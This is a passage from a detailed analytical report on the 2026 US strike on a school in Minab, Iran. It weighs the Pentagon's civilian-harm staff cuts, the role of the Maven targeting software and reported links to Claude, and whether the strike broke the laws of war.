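| CENTCOM, lower starting figure | 10 | 1 | 90% |

The Center's figures are the best sourced because they come from its own annual report, which The Intercept describes in *Hegseth’s War Department Slashed Civilian Protection Staff, Brought in AI Assessments* (2026). ProPublica's totals for the whole programme come from current and former officials.

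The often repeated figure of 90 percent goes back at least to Ryan's article of 9 March. Unnamed people familiar with the matter told her that total staff across the military had fallen by about 90 percent from a peak of nearly 200. ProPublica's later totals give 88 percent, so the figure is roughly right for the programme as a whole, but it is wrong for the Center. The Daily Beast's *Brutal Reality of Pentagon Pete’s Massive Cuts Exposed* applies it to a Center workforce of 200, when the Center had about 40 people.

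In April a group of senators wrote, in the U.S. Senate's *Letter to Secretary Hegseth on Civilian Harm War in Iran* (2026), that staff at the commands had fallen "by more than 90 percent". That fits the other numbers, which show that the programme, not counting the Center, shrank from about 160 people to 15, or by 91 percent.

The figures for CENTCOM are less consistent. At a hearing in May, Senator Mark Kelly told Admiral Cooper that the staff had gone "from ten down to one", according to his office's *In SASC Hearing, Kelly Demands Answers on Cuts to Civilian Protection Staff*. Vacancies may explain the difference between ten and 16, since many parts of the department had trouble hiring for the programme. Ryan reported a smaller cut of two-thirds, which left "only a handful" of full-time staff.

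CENTCOM may have brought some of those people back. Both Ryan and ProPublica wrote in March that it had reassigned staff or refilled posts for the Iran campaign, but neither gave a date. Anyone who arrived after 28 February was too late to check the first day's targets.

The senators said the Pentagon had removed civilian-harm specialists from the teams that develop targets. Hvylya's *Hegseth Slashes Pentagon Civilian Protection Staff by 90%*, which summarizes reporting by The Economist, says that CENTCOM's heaviest losses were among planners and people inside strike cells. Those staff were the most likely to have seen the Minab target before the attack.

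The Pentagon has since considered reversing some of the cuts. In April 2026 Elbridge Colby, the undersecretary for policy, proposed a programme of 70 full-time staff, about 35% of the original number and the same level that nine commanders had chosen a year earlier. Political Wire's *A Tragedy in Iran Might Persuade Hegseth to Change Course* (2026) quotes a late-July report in The Atlantic that a plan to restore up to half of the lost roles was awaiting Hegseth's signature. He is not known to have signed it. *US absent as western powers meet on wartime protections for civilians* (Allam and Rose, 2026) reported that the US had co-founded a group on protecting civilians but sent no delegation to its September meeting at NATO headquarters.

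### What the inspector general found

The Pentagon's internal watchdog, the DoD Inspector General (2026), published an evaluation of the action plan on 13 May 2026. Some accounts wrongly credit the Army's inspector general, perhaps because the Army ran the Center.

One federal law requires the Pentagon to have a policy on civilian casualties and a senior civilian official who oversees compliance with it. Another requires the Pentagon to operate the Center and lists the Center's duties.

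The inspector general concluded that the department "may not comply" with its own civilian-harm policy, which the first law requires, because it lacked many of the necessary people and tools. The Center also lacked some of what it needed to carry out its legal duties. Three of its nine statutory purposes depended on a database of civilian harm that the Army had stopped funding. News reports often overstate these conclusions, saying the inspector general found that the military could no longer comply with either law.

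Colby replied that the department was complying with the law, because it had appointed the senior official and the Center still had full-time staff. The inspector general disagreed that the appointment was enough, since the law also requires that official to develop the policy and make sure the department follows it. The inspector general added that Colby had not explained how the Center would perform its required functions with what it had left. *Congress clashes with Pentagon over civilian harm reduction program* (Army Times, 2026) reports that Representative Adam Smith told the Army's leader, "You are in violation of the law right now."

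Wes Bryant, who was the Center's chief of harm assessments until the cuts, told The Intercept (2026) that the report was a "whitewash" that played down the damage. Just Security, a law and policy journal, noted concerns about the independence of the inspector general's office after the administration dismissed the previous inspector general. If the office softened its findings, the programme was in a worse state than the report described.

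The evaluation ended in September 2025, so it did not examine the Minab strike, but it shows that the programme was far from finished before the cuts. By February 2025 the department had fully met none of the 11 objectives, and had only partly met the one on mistaken identification of targets. New rules required commands to consider the civilian environment when choosing targets, but their intelligence products did not yet reflect this. Only three of ten commands could show that they had even partly addressed that environment in their operational or contingency plans.

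The Pentagon had also made the DIA, whose outdated data reportedly led to the strike, responsible for analyzing the civilian environment. A full civilian-harm team at CENTCOM might therefore have received its information from the agency that had listed the school as a military building.

### The case that the cuts mattered

The best evidence is CENTCOM's prewar warning, in its memo to Hegseth's staff, that reducing or ending the programme would bring "an increased risk of target misidentification". CENTCOM named the kind of error that officials later described in Minab, although it was defending its own posts and so had reason to stress the danger. General Erik Kurilla, who then led CENTCOM, was among the senior officers who appealed to Hegseth to keep the programme.

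Former staff told ProPublica that the programme could have made a difference in Iran, because its staff would have mapped civilian sites and updated the no-strike list before the campaign. Bryant and others who lost their posts are not neutral, but checking for schools was part of their work, and the Minab school was easy to find. Human Rights Watch said that the use of old data, if confirmed, would suggest a breakdown in safeguards that US forces had built in recent years, including teams that advised on the civilian environment.

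According to summaries of a Bloomberg report of 18 September, officials involved in the Pentagon's own review listed the staff cuts among the causes of the strike. This is the closest thing to an official finding, though the summaries contain no explanation of how the officials reached it. Senators had raised the same possibility in April, and an article of impeachment against Hegseth also cites the cuts.

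A team could have attempted to check every first-day target, which was impossible for one person. At ten minutes per target, CENTCOM's original 16 people would have needed about ten and a half hours each, the minimum team of nine less than 19 hours each, and one person more than four working weeks. However, not all of the 16 would have been trained to read satellite images, and they had other duties.

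### The case that they did not decide the outcome

The target record was wrong long before the cuts, and it stayed wrong through 2024, while the programme was at or near full strength and had a team at CENTCOM. Staff reportedly reviewed the site several times after 2019, though it is not known whether anyone from the programme took part.

This is a serious objection, but it does not show that the team would have missed the school in 2026. The team was not responsible for auditing every entry in the target database. Its detailed work on Iran would have begun when commanders started planning a campaign, and by then most of its staff had left.

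Even a warning from these staff might not have changed anything. According to CNN's sources, commanders had already ignored alerts that their intelligence was years old. A defence official told The Intercept that Hegseth's subordinates would have sidelined even a fully staffed Center. But the official was talking about the Center, and a specialist inside CENTCOM's targeting team who could say "this building is a school" would have been harder to ignore.

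Critics of the programme said the law of war and normal targeting procedures already protected civilians, and that extra oversight could make commanders hesitate. The Minab strike does not support the first claim, because the normal procedures were still in place and failed to identify the school.

The Pentagon maintains that it still protects civilians. Its civilian-harm policy remains in force, and Cooper told a hearing in 2025 that he wanted to make the programme's ideas "part of our culture". The Center's remaining staff have also helped develop software to show commanders more about civilian life around a target, but nobody has reported that CENTCOM used it to check the Minab site. Asked about the school, Hegseth has repeatedly said that the US does not target civilians. The New York Times' *Pete Hegseth boasts of ‘maximum’ engagement from US in Iran* points out that deliberate targeting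 is not the issue. A policy against attacking schools cannot prevent a mistaken strike if nobody checks whether the building is a school.

Evidence from other campaigns does little to isolate the effect of the staff cuts. The Pentagon has acknowledged killing 153 civilians in Yemen, most of them in two strikes, in spring 2025, when the programme was already losing staff. But the administration had also increased the number of strikes and given commanders more freedom to order them, which could have raised the toll even if the programme had been fully staffed.

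### What evidence would decide it?

CENTCOM's review records from 2023 and 2024 would be the most direct evidence of whether the staff would have caught the error. If its civilian-harm team reviewed the compound while the team was at full strength and raised no concern, the later cuts probably made little difference. If the team had never seen the target, the question is whether the procedures in force before the cuts would have sent it to them before the war.

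It would also help to know whether the school was on the no-strike list. If it was, somebody failed to check the target against the list, a routine task that does not need a team of 16. If it was not, adding it was the kind of work the programme existed to do.

The team's record on other targets would show how well it caught such errors, but the Pentagon has not published how many misidentified sites the team found in a year or how often commanders dropped a target after an objection. According to The Intercept's sources, the Center's remaining staff are not allowed to investigate the Minab strike, so the inquiry may not hear from the people best placed to say what a full team would have checked.

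## What part did AI play?

In the best-supported account, the Maven Smart System, the US military's main targeting software, used an outdated record and recommended the site for attack on the first day of the war, and some CENTCOM staff trusted its recommendations too much. Officials involved in the Pentagon's unpublished review described this to Bloomberg in September 2026. AI probably did not find the school and propose it as a new target, and people still had to approve the strike. Claude, an AI model made by the US company Anthropic, was part of Maven at the time, but no published evidence shows that it helped choose the school.

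### How the Maven Smart System works

Project Maven began in 2017, when US drones were filming far more than analysts could watch. The Pentagon wanted image-recognition software to do the first sorting. Google worked on the project until 2018 and withdrew after its employees protested. Palantir, a US data company, took over as the main partner and built the Maven Smart System, which brings many kinds of intelligence together on one screen. CSIS's *What Is Maven Smart System, and What Does It Do?* describes its main functions from Palantir documents and Pentagon demonstrations, and The Washington Post reported how the military used it to plan the Iran campaign. In outline, a target passes through these steps:

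1. Maven collects satellite images, drone video, radar data, intercepted communications and documents, and shows them on a shared map. CENTCOM's version drew on 179 data sources in 2024.
2. Image-recognition models label objects that may be targets and put a yellow box around them. Analysts check the labels.
3. A user moves a possible target into the targeting process. Maven can also suggest targets, supply their coordinates and rank them by importance.
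4. The software compares the aircraft, ships or other forces that could attack the target, taking account of distance, time and fuel, and recommends an option.
5. Once someone with the authority to do so has approved the strike, a user can send the order from the same screen.
6. Afterwards, Maven helps staff to assess the damage.

At a Palantir conference in March, Cameron Stanley, the Pentagon's chief digital and AI officer, demonstrated how a user turns a detection into a target. Truthdig's *Palantir’s ‘Workflow’ of AI-Directed Death*, a critical commentary, quotes him describing the steps as "left click, right click, left click". Staff had previously moved the same information by hand between eight or nine systems.

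Targeting the compound in Minab did not require most of this. It was a fixed site with known coordinates, whereas the military's AI is mostly designed to identify unknown or moving targets, according to Albergotti. No image-recognition model had to find it, so Maven's part would have begun at the third step, with an existing record.

US procedure requires a person to approve every target, whether or not AI suggested it. The Yeshiva World reports that, according to Pentagon officials, Maven cannot select or remove a target on its own. This means that somebody approved the attack on the school, but it does not show how long that person spent on it or whether they looked at anything other than the record. The customer also partly decides how much of the work people do in such a system. Polly Scully, who leads Palantir's UK defence business, told the defence publication Janes that the company's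 software could adapt to how far a military wanted to automate targeting, within the law. Another Palantir representative gave an example, unrelated to Iran, in which the pilot only had to confirm the attack by releasing the missile.

### Where Claude was reported to fit in

Claude is a large language model, an AI that reads and writes text. Palantir announced in November 2024 that it would bring Claude to classified government networks. A week before the war, Fortune (2026) described Claude as the only large language model authorised on the Pentagon's classified networks.

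Most accounts describe Claude as a tool for searching and summarising information. Albergotti writes that it quickly scans relevant documents and summarises them for Maven. According to CSIS, Palantir's language-model tools let staff analyse uploaded documents and build assistants that answer questions about military data. Sean Batir, a former chief technology officer for Maven at the National Geospatial-Intelligence Agency, said such models could also find patterns in thousands of image detections and help analysts develop possible courses of action.

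Two articles give Claude a larger role. Klare (2026) writes in *AI Plays Major Role in the War on Iran* that commanders can use Maven and Claude together to list targets and rank them by strategic importance. Livingstone (2026) adds in *Deadly Iran school strike casts shadow over Pentagon’s AI targeting push* that Claude drafts legal justifications for strikes. Neither article cites a source for these details. The Washington Post reported that software suggested and ranked targets for the Iran campaign, but it attributed this to Maven, which contains image-recognition models, ranking software and ordinary databases as well as Claude. No report identifies which of these components handled the Minab record.

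### One target every 86 seconds

During the war's opening 24 hours, US forces struck over 1,000 targets, by the count in the CENTCOM fact sheets and other military statements that Defense One drew on for *First 24 hours of Trump's war on Iran, by the numbers* (2026). That is an average of about one target every 86 seconds.

Many people work on targets at once, and much of the work happens before the first missile is launched, so this average shows how much there was to check, not how long anyone spent on each target or how well they checked it. If 50 reviewers had divided 1,000 targets among themselves, they could have spent 72 minutes on each and finished within 24 hours, even if they had started only when the war did. General Caine said that the opening attack followed months, and in some cases years, of planning for that set of targets, according to Sentinel Assam.

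People who blame AI for the strike may mean that it nominated the school as a target, that it processed a target already in the database, that it sped up targeting so much that people checked less, or that nobody used it to look for the change at the site. The evidence is much stronger for some of these claims than for others.

### Did AI nominate the school?

This would mean that software classified the building as a military target and suggested it when no person had. The Washington Post did not rule this out. It reported on 11 March that Maven had suggested targets for the campaign, but it could not establish whether the school was a recent addition to the target list. A former senior defence official warned the newspaper against assuming that Maven or generative AI was involved at all.

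A week later, Albergotti's sources blamed people and thought the compound was probably an old target. Much of what they told him was about how the military usually chooses targets, so it is only indirect evidence about this one. But later reports of an analyst's note in 2019 support their view that the target was old, because if those reports are right, the record existed well before planning for this war began.

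Officials also told The New York Times in March that new technology was unlikely to have caused the error. Klare quotes this but also writes that, according to a preliminary CENTCOM assessment, the school had been added to "an AI-generated target list". This claim is much stronger than anything in the news reports about the preliminary findings, and he makes it just after saying that AI's role is unclear. AI did not nominate the school unless CENTCOM's assessment contains something that other reporters missed.

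### Did AI process a target that was already in the database?

AI probably played a part. People involved in the Pentagon's review told Bloomberg that military records still labelled the site as an IRGC facility and that Maven included it among its recommended targets for the first day, according to EconoTimes' *Petraeus Says He Believes Human Made Final Call in AI-Assisted Minab Strike* (2026).

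An essay in The Guardian, *AI got the blame for the Iran school bombing* (2026), had made a similar argument in the spring. According to heise online's *Alleged US attack on school in Iran*, the essay blamed an outdated database entry that passed through fast, software-supported targeting without enough human review, not a language model. At that stage, the argument was mainly an inference from how Maven works. Bloomberg's account is considerably stronger because its sources had been involved in the review, although they were also unnamed.

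This is compatible with what Albergotti's sources said. Software passed on a mistake that people had made in the record. How much the software contributed depends on what "recommended" means. If a planner asked for every IRGC naval site in southern Iran and Maven returned a list, Maven did little more than an ordinary database search. If Maven compared thousands of possible targets and placed this one in the first day's attack, it may have affected whether the school was hit, because a site can stay in a target database for years without anyone attacking it. The summaries of Bloomberg's findings do not say which happened.

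### Did the pace mean that people checked less?

Bloomberg's sources said that some CENTCOM personnel had placed too much confidence in Maven's recommendations. Outlets that retold the findings worded this in different ways. Erfan wrote of "overreliance on artificial intelligence", Chennamkulath's *How an AI-assisted ‘Kill Chain’ led to the Minab school strike* (2026) refers to "heavy reliance on AI-enabled systems", and Outlook India's *Outdated Intelligence, Stale Imagery* (2026) says that AI-assisted targeting contributed to the strike. Only Erfan's wording is clearly a criticism of the people using the software.

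Researchers call the tendency to defer to a machine "automation bias". *Blame the Pentagon, Not AI, for Preventable Targeting Mistakes* (Crootof, 2026) gives the example of the USS Vincennes, an American warship that shot down an Iranian airliner in 1988, killing 290 people. The ship's combat system had marked the aircraft with the symbol for a fighter jet, and the crew trusted the symbol despite contradictory data, including the plane's size. Reviewers could have made a similar mistake with Minab if they saw the site labeled as a naval facility on Maven's map and did not ask where the label came from or how old it was.

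Maven also reduces the number of people who handle each target. In exercises in 2023 and 2024, a US Army corps using Maven had about 20 people in its targeting cell. According to an assessment that CSIS quotes, they performed as well as a cell of more than 2,000 people from the 2003 invasion of Iraq. With fewer people involved, there are fewer chances for someone to point out that a building looks like a school. But CSIS maintains that Maven can speed up decisions without losing rigour, partly because analysts check the labels AI produces. Those checks would not have helped here, because the wrong label came from the military's own database.

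Louis Mosley, who heads Palantir in the UK and Europe, disputes the idea that the software rushes commanders. In a BBC interview republished by MyJoyOnline, he said that faster action resulted from greater efficiency. He has a point, since time saved on assembling a target list could go into checking it, but the US used the speed to strike more targets. Commanders made that decision, and CNN's sources said they also bypassed warnings about old intelligence. By one account, those warnings were alerts built into the platform that staff use to develop targets. If that platform was Maven, CENTCOM accepted the software's target recommendations but ignored its alerts about old data, which haste explains better than simple faith in AI does.

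It is harder to say whether the school would have escaped if the US had worked more slowly. CSIS seems to overstate the change when it says that striking 1,000 targets in a day was ten times what had been possible before Maven. According to NDTV's *When Death Strikes 900 Times In 12 Hours*, Admiral Cooper said the attack was double the scale of the "shock and awe" bombing of Iraq, which suggests that the US could already hit several hundred targets a day in 2003. A shorter target list might have left out a partly converted base in Minab, but it could also have included it. Defense One's summary of the first targets includes IRGC headquarters and anti-ship missile sites, and the US may have had the compound on file as the base of a coastal missile unit.

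Judging by the officials' account, staff probably relied on Maven when they should have checked its sources. The account does not show that they failed to check because of the software, since the rushed order, the staff cuts and the bypassed warnings would have had the same effect.

### Could AI have caught the mistake?

Reviewers could request image-comparison software that would probably have detected the new walls and gates, but Albergotti could not establish whether anyone did. He argues that AI would have been unlikely to make this error, since it can process far more information than human analysts, and even an internet search could have revealed the school.

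The military's actions after the strike suggest that it had not been using AI in this way, at least not routinely. CENTCOM, the Pentagon's Maven office and Palantir made dozens of changes to Maven, according to The Yeshiva World. It can now reassess the intelligence behind a target, flag inconsistencies and help analysts work out whether a building is military or civilian. Some of these functions may have existed before in a weaker form. Experts quoted by The Decoder hope for a further automatic check that would compare targets with public services such as Google Maps and send anything suspicious to a person.

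AI checks also make mistakes. Livingstone cites Pentagon data published in 2024 in which Maven identified objects correctly about 60% of the time, compared with 84% for human analysts. In bad weather or poor visibility, Maven's accuracy fell below 30%. These figures are at least two years old, and they measure object recognition in single pictures, which may be harder than noticing a new wall by comparing two pictures of the same place. Busy staff could also have learned to ignore a tool that raised too many false alarms.

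In Minab, though, even a mediocre tool would have had several chances to flag the site, because the wall, the playground markings and the painted yards were visible for years. An analyst could have dismissed a false alarm in a few minutes. This is the second-best supported of the four claims, after the claim that Maven processed the existing record. It is a criticism of how the military used AI, not of what AI did.

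### What the Pentagon, Palantir and Anthropic have said

The Pentagon has not said publicly whether AI played a part in the strike on the school. Defence Secretary Hegseth's office referred The Washington Post's questions about it to CENTCOM, which declined to comment during the investigation. Cooper said on 11 March that US forces were using "a variety of advanced AI tools" and that humans would always make the final decisions on what to shoot. When the BBC asked who would be responsible if Maven contributed to a mistake, the Pentagon did not answer, citing "operational security".

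Palantir declined to comment to the Post. Mosley later told the BBC that Maven was a "support tool", that a human always made the final decision, and that the military was responsible for how it used Maven's output. Asked about commanders who might press their officers to approve whatever Maven recommended, he said this was a question for Palantir's military customers.

Anthropic also declined to comment in March. In June its chief executive, Dario Amodei, told Bloomberg that the strike was "a really terrible thing to happen" and that the company did not know exactly how the military had used its models, The Next Web (2026) reported. He said the use had not violated Anthropic's policies, because "a human made that final call, not Claude", as quoted by Amnesty International USA. If Anthropic does not know how the military used Claude, Amodei cannot have confirmed this from the company's own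 records and was presumably relying on the Pentagon's account of its procedures. There is also some doubt about what the policies were. Fortune wrote in February that Anthropic banned "lethal" or "kinetic" military uses, while CSIS mentions limits only on fully autonomous weapons and mass domestic surveillance. Under the broader ban, a human's final approval might not have made the use permissible.

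All of these parties have interests to protect. Palantir sells Maven to the Pentagon under a contract worth up to $1.3 billion, and in the spring the department was making the system a permanent programme. In Anthropic's March lawsuit against the government, its lawyers cited reports that the US had used Claude in the attack on Iran, which helped to show that the Pentagon did not really consider the model dangerous. But by June the company had good reason to distance Claude from the strike on the school.

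The unnamed sources have interests too. Officers who run the targeting process may prefer to blame the software, and supporters of military AI may prefer to blame analysts. Jack Shanahan, the retired general whom several reporters consulted, was the founding director of Project Maven, but he has warned publicly that people using it could become "overly reliant on machine outputs". David Petraeus, another retired general, said on 23 October that he believed a person had made the final decision, though EconoTimes notes that this was his own assessment.

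Bloomberg's sources complained that people approved Maven's recommendations too readily. The statement that a human made the final decision is almost certainly true, but it is consistent with that complaint.

### How the link to Claude hardened

Claude received so much attention partly because Anthropic and the Pentagon were in a public dispute when the war began. Anthropic had refused to let the military use Claude for "any lawful use" and insisted on keeping its limits on mass domestic surveillance and fully autonomous weapons. The Pentagon then labelled the company a "supply chain risk", which required Pentagon contractors to remove Claude from their work for the department, and President Trump ordered federal agencies to stop using the model within six months. According to Anthropic's lawsuit, the bombing of Iran started within hours. *Federal Court Strikes Down Pentagon AI Ban* (Prior,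 2026) reports that Judge Rita Lin ruled in late August that the label was illegal and that the government had retaliated against Anthropic for resisting unrestricted use. When journalists began covering the strike, they already had a well-known AI model and a dispute about weapons to write about, while hardly anyone had heard of the target database. On 12 March, the day after The New York Times traced the error to old data, Channel 4 News still asked in *Inside Anthropic's battle with the Pentagon* whether the mistake was human or had come from Anthropic.

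Databases of AI failures then recorded AI's role in the strike as a finding, though it was still an open question. The AI Incident Database, a public catalogue of harms linked to AI, lists the strike as number 1492. *Incident 1492* has "purportedly" and "reportedly" in its title and says only that the campaign's targeting workflow used Maven and Claude. But its machine-assigned labels give "AI" as the main cause and "lack of capability or robustness" as the type of risk. Its two sources are the Washington Post article, which did not establish that AI was involved in the strike on the school, and the Guardian essay, whose title says that AI "got the blame".

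The Organisation for Economic Co-operation and Development (OECD) runs a monitor that collects news about AI and summarises it automatically. The summary in *AI Targeting Error Leads to Civilian Deaths in Iran* (2026) states that a US military AI system, "reportedly Claude, caused a fatal targeting error". Just below it, an automated explanation says that no direct harm has occurred and classifies the event as a possible future danger. The explanation seems to come from an article about Anthropic's contract dispute. Most of the articles shown with the entry are Italian pieces from mid-March on that dispute and related subjects, and only one, an opinion article, appears to mention a fatal error by Claude. The OECD warns readers not to treat the monitor's content as its official view, but a search engine or another AI model may repeat the summary without the warning.

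Two later entries in the monitor contradict the first. In April, OECD's *US Military Uses Palantir AI System in Iran War* (2026) blamed Maven's recommendations. OECD's *Anthropic's Claude AI Implicated in Deadly Iranian School Attack* (2026) followed in June, after an interview in which Amodei said he did not know what role Claude had played.

The figure of 1,000 targets changed in a similar way as people repeated it.

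| Source | What the figure of about 1,000 refers to |
|---|---|
| Defense One, from CENTCOM | Targets that US forces struck in 24 hours |
| NDTV | Strike options that Maven produced on the first day |
| OECD, April summary | Strike options that Maven "rapidly generated" |
| The Decoder | Targets that Claude suggested on the first day |

CENTCOM has not said how many of the 1,000 targets came from software. Livingstone, citing The Washington Post, writes that Maven generated hundreds of strike coordinates in the first 24 hours, which would be fewer than the number of targets struck.

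By the summer, suspicion had spread to Grok, the model made by Elon Musk's company xAI. Truthdig asked in the headline of *Release the Minab Report* (2026) whether Grok helped to kill the children. *AI-Enabled Targeting and the Structural Strain on International Humanitarian Law* (Woodcock and Dorsey, 2026), a legal analysis published in July, repeats reports that the US attacked about 5,000 targets within 96 hours and that Grok generated 2,000 of them. Both numbers are doubtful. CENTCOM's total was 5,500 on 11 March, the twelfth day of the war, and NDTV counted just over 2,000 in the first six days. If Claude was the only language model authorised on classified networks a week before the war, Grok could hardly have been producing targets there during the war's first four days.

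Claude's own answers cannot settle what part it played. A journalist at The New Republic asked it about the war, and the subtitle of the article, *Claude Is Guilt-Ridden About the War*, presents its replies as regret at having helped to select targets. But a public chatbot has no access to what another copy did on a classified network. Its answers come from its training, the conversation and any articles it can look up, including the ones that had already blamed it.

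### Would it have happened without AI?

Woodcock and Dorsey think it is too narrow to ask whether AI mistook a school for a military site. In their view, AI turned old errors into attacks faster and in greater numbers, and gave people less chance to notice them, even if it did not create the faulty intelligence. They point out that slow steps in a process give people time to check facts and raise doubts. A screen that combines many sources can also hide where a piece of information came from. A date that would stand out on a paper file is easy to miss when 179 sources appear on one map.

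The US made the same kind of error long before it had such software. The bombing of the Chinese embassy in Belgrade in 1999 also came from wrong information that planners assumed somebody else had checked. Speed was not the main problem there, because NATO's air campaign was already in its seventh week. Crootof argues this more broadly, pointing to the US strikes on the Kunduz hospital in 2015 and on a family in Kabul in 2021. She cites research on more than 2,000 incidents which found that misidentification caused half the cases of civilian harm in Afghanistan. She blames the Pentagon's decision-making process and argues that blaming the technology would leave that process unchanged.

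The neglect of the database also has little to do with AI. Woodcock and Dorsey themselves cite a former DIA analyst who said in Sky's documentary that facility records went years without review, although the rules required one every three to five years. The analyst said managers knew this and accepted it.

This error can happen without AI, as it did in Belgrade, but AI may still affect how often it happens. Suppose that one target record in 200 is dangerously wrong and that nobody checks. A force that strikes 100 targets a day will hit a wrong one about every two days. At 1,000 targets a day, it will hit about five wrong ones daily, even if the software adds no errors. To keep the number of wrong strikes from rising, the military would have had to make its checks ten times as effective at catching bad records. Before the war, it cut the staff who did some of that checking, and it added the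 anomaly warnings to Maven only after the school was hit.

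## Did the strike break the laws of war?

The United States very probably broke international humanitarian law, which governs whom and what armed forces may attack and how much care they must take. The building was a school, and US forces do not seem to have done everything they reasonably could to find that out. Whether anyone committed a war crime is less certain. That depends on what the people who chose and approved the target knew, and on whether the law requires intent or also covers recklessness, which means knowingly taking a serious risk. In September 2026, a UN fact-finding mission said there were reasonable grounds to believe that the strike was a war crime based on recklessness.

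### Which rules bind the United States

The US, Israel and Iran have all joined the four Geneva Conventions of 1949, but those mainly protect people in enemy hands, such as prisoners, and contain few rules on choosing targets. The most detailed rules on targeting are in Additional Protocol I, a 1977 addition to the Conventions that none of the three has joined. According to *The 28 February 2026 Minab School Attack* (Boothby, 2026), an analysis by a former senior Royal Air Force lawyer, the Protocol's core rules still bind all three countries as customary law, meaning practices that states follow because they consider them legally required.

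| Rule | What it requires | Why it binds the US |
|---|---|---|
| Distinction | Attack only military objectives, never civilians or civilian objects | Custom |
| Presumption of civilian status | In case of doubt, treat a place such as a school as civilian | Custom, which the Pentagon's manual has recognised since 2023 |
| Verification | Do everything feasible to check that the target is military | Custom |
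| Proportionality | Do not attack if the expected civilian harm would be excessive compared with the military gain | Custom |
| Warning | Warn civilians of attacks that may affect them, unless circumstances do not permit it | Custom and, in an older form, the 1907 Hague Regulations, which the US has ratified |

Under the protocol, a place is a military objective only if it contributes effectively to military action and destroying it offers a definite military advantage "in the circumstances ruling at the time". The school building had reportedly once been the compound's headquarters, but its past use is irrelevant under this test.

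The Pentagon's Law of War Manual used to say that customary law did not include a presumption of civilian status. In *Was the Attack on an Iranian Primary School a War Crime?*, Kumar (2026), Human Rights Watch's crisis advocacy director, notes that a 2023 revision recognised one. The presumption could have protected the pupils in Minab only if someone had doubted that the building was military. The targeting record apparently listed it as military, though the record's age should arguably have raised doubt.

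Countries also disagree about what the duty to verify targets requires. Kumar writes that Australia, France and the Netherlands, among others, read the rule as requiring accurate intelligence on protected places before an attack. The US manual requires forces to distinguish between targets in good faith, using the information available to them at the time. On its own, that standard would excuse an attacker who had never looked for information, but the manual also describes precautions as "affirmative duties", things that forces must do.

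Human rights law adds little under the usual American reading. Boothby says the International Covenant on Civil and Political Rights, which the US joined in 1992, did not protect the pupils because it covers only people who are both inside a state's own territory and under its jurisdiction. The UN committee that monitors the treaty disagrees and says the right to life also covers people abroad whom a state's military action foreseeably affects.

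### Did the United States break the law?

A state can break these rules without anyone meaning to, so calling the strike a mistake does not answer the question.

Lawyers differ slightly on the rule of distinction. Joseph Orenstein argues in Just Security's *When Intelligence Fails* that the target must in fact be a military objective, whatever the attacker believed, so an attack on a school breaks the rule on its face. The US accepts an attack as lawful if the attacker reasonably and in good faith believed the target was military, and whether that belief was reasonable depends on how well planners had checked it. Boothby also thinks planners should be judged by the information available to them at the time, but still says the strike appears to have breached the rule.

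The US position is weakest on verification. How much checking is feasible depends on the time and resources available, so a crew deciding whether to hit a moving launcher can do less than planners studying a fixed building. Boothby says that the long military build-up gave planners "every incentive and opportunity" to choose the first day's targets with great care. Recent images showed the school's wall, gates and painted yards. Amnesty International's *USA/Iran* (2026) adds that a military with much better intelligence could have confirmed before the strike that the building was separate from the compound, since journalists and other organisations did so promptly afterwards.

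The best defence for the US is in its own manual, which says that poor military judgment, including mistakes that kill civilians, does not by itself breach the duty to take precautions. This defence might cover an analyst who studied a recent picture and misread it. It is much harder to apply if, as CNN's sources said, commanders went ahead after warnings that their intelligence was years old.

The analyst's 2019 note also counts against the US as a state because, if the reports are right, the government already had the information it needed and failed to pass it to the people who set the coordinates. The note is much weaker evidence that an officer who never saw it is guilty.

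Using software does not reduce the duty to verify a target. Marta Bo, a researcher on law and military technology, writes in the Asser Institute's *Three questions regarding the US’ strike on the Minab school in Iran* (2026) that targeting platforms can flag old data and prompt further checks. In her view, failing to set them up that way would itself breach the duty to take precautions.

The proportionality rule adds little to the case about the school building itself. If planners thought it was an empty naval building, they would have expected almost no civilian deaths, and Just Security points out that the strike would then pass the test, but on false premises. The rule would have mattered if they had known that the building next to their other targets was a school. Amnesty International suggests that US forces could then have struck at night or given a warning. The US might answer that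 a warning would have given up surprise on the first day of the war. That argument is weaker for Minab than for the first targets in Tehran, because strikes elsewhere in Iran had begun earlier that morning.

Attackers must also suspend an attack once it becomes clear that the target is not military. Just Security argues that this duty applied to the strike on the school, which it describes as a "triple-tap" with time for reassessment between impacts. The argument fits the afternoon wave better, because the morning salvo was over too quickly for anyone to reconsider.

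### When does a mistake become a war crime?

Courts try individuals, not states, for war crimes. Human Rights Watch defines a war crime as a serious violation of the laws of war that an individual commits deliberately or recklessly. A failure to take precautions is not automatically a war crime, even when many people die because of it.

| State of mind | What it would mean in Minab | Did the US break the law? | Did someone commit a war crime? |
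|---|---|---|---|
| Honest and reasonable mistake | Staff made proper checks and still took the school for a naval building | Disputed; no, on the American view | No |
| Negligence | Staff should have found the school but did not realise that the record might be wrong | Yes | No, though US military law may treat it as dereliction of duty |
| Recklessness | Someone knew of a serious risk that the building was civilian and approved the attack without checking | Yes | Disputed |
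| Intent | Someone knew that it was a school and chose to attack it | Yes | Yes |

The answer also depends on the charge. The Rome Statute, the treaty that created the International Criminal Court, makes it a crime to intentionally direct an attack against a civilian object. It has no separate crime of launching an indiscriminate attack, which is one not directed at a specific military objective. The UN mission chose this second charge, which comes from customary law.

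### Is recklessness enough?

Under customary law, recklessness is probably enough for a war crime. Kumar cites a study by the International Committee of the Red Cross, which says that an act must be committed "willfully" to be a war crime, and that this covers both intent and recklessness. The Italian jurist Antonio Cassese took the same view in 1999. His example was a person who shells a town, taking a high and unjustifiable risk of killing civilians without wanting to kill them. The International Criminal Tribunal for the former Yugoslavia (ICTY) accepted in its 1998 Delalić judgment that taking an excessive risk could show the necessary intention. In the Stanislav Galić case in 2003, it said that someone who "recklessly attacks civilians acts willfully".

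These precedents fit Minab only partly. Galić commanded the forces that shelled and sniped at Sarajevo, a besieged city that he knew was full of civilians. The officers who approved the strike on Minab may not have known that any civilians were in the building. The Galić judges also said that, where a victim's status was in doubt, the prosecution had to show that no reasonable person could have believed the victim was a combatant.

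The bombing of the Chinese embassy in Belgrade is closer to what happened in Minab. In 2000 a committee advising the ICTY's prosecutor accepted that recklessness was enough for the crime of attacking civilians, but still recommended against investigating the embassy bombing. It thought the aircrew were not to blame for being given the wrong target, nor senior leaders for wrong information supplied by another agency. CENTCOM officers could make a similar argument about the DIA. The strength of that argument depends on whether anyone had warned the officers not to trust the data.

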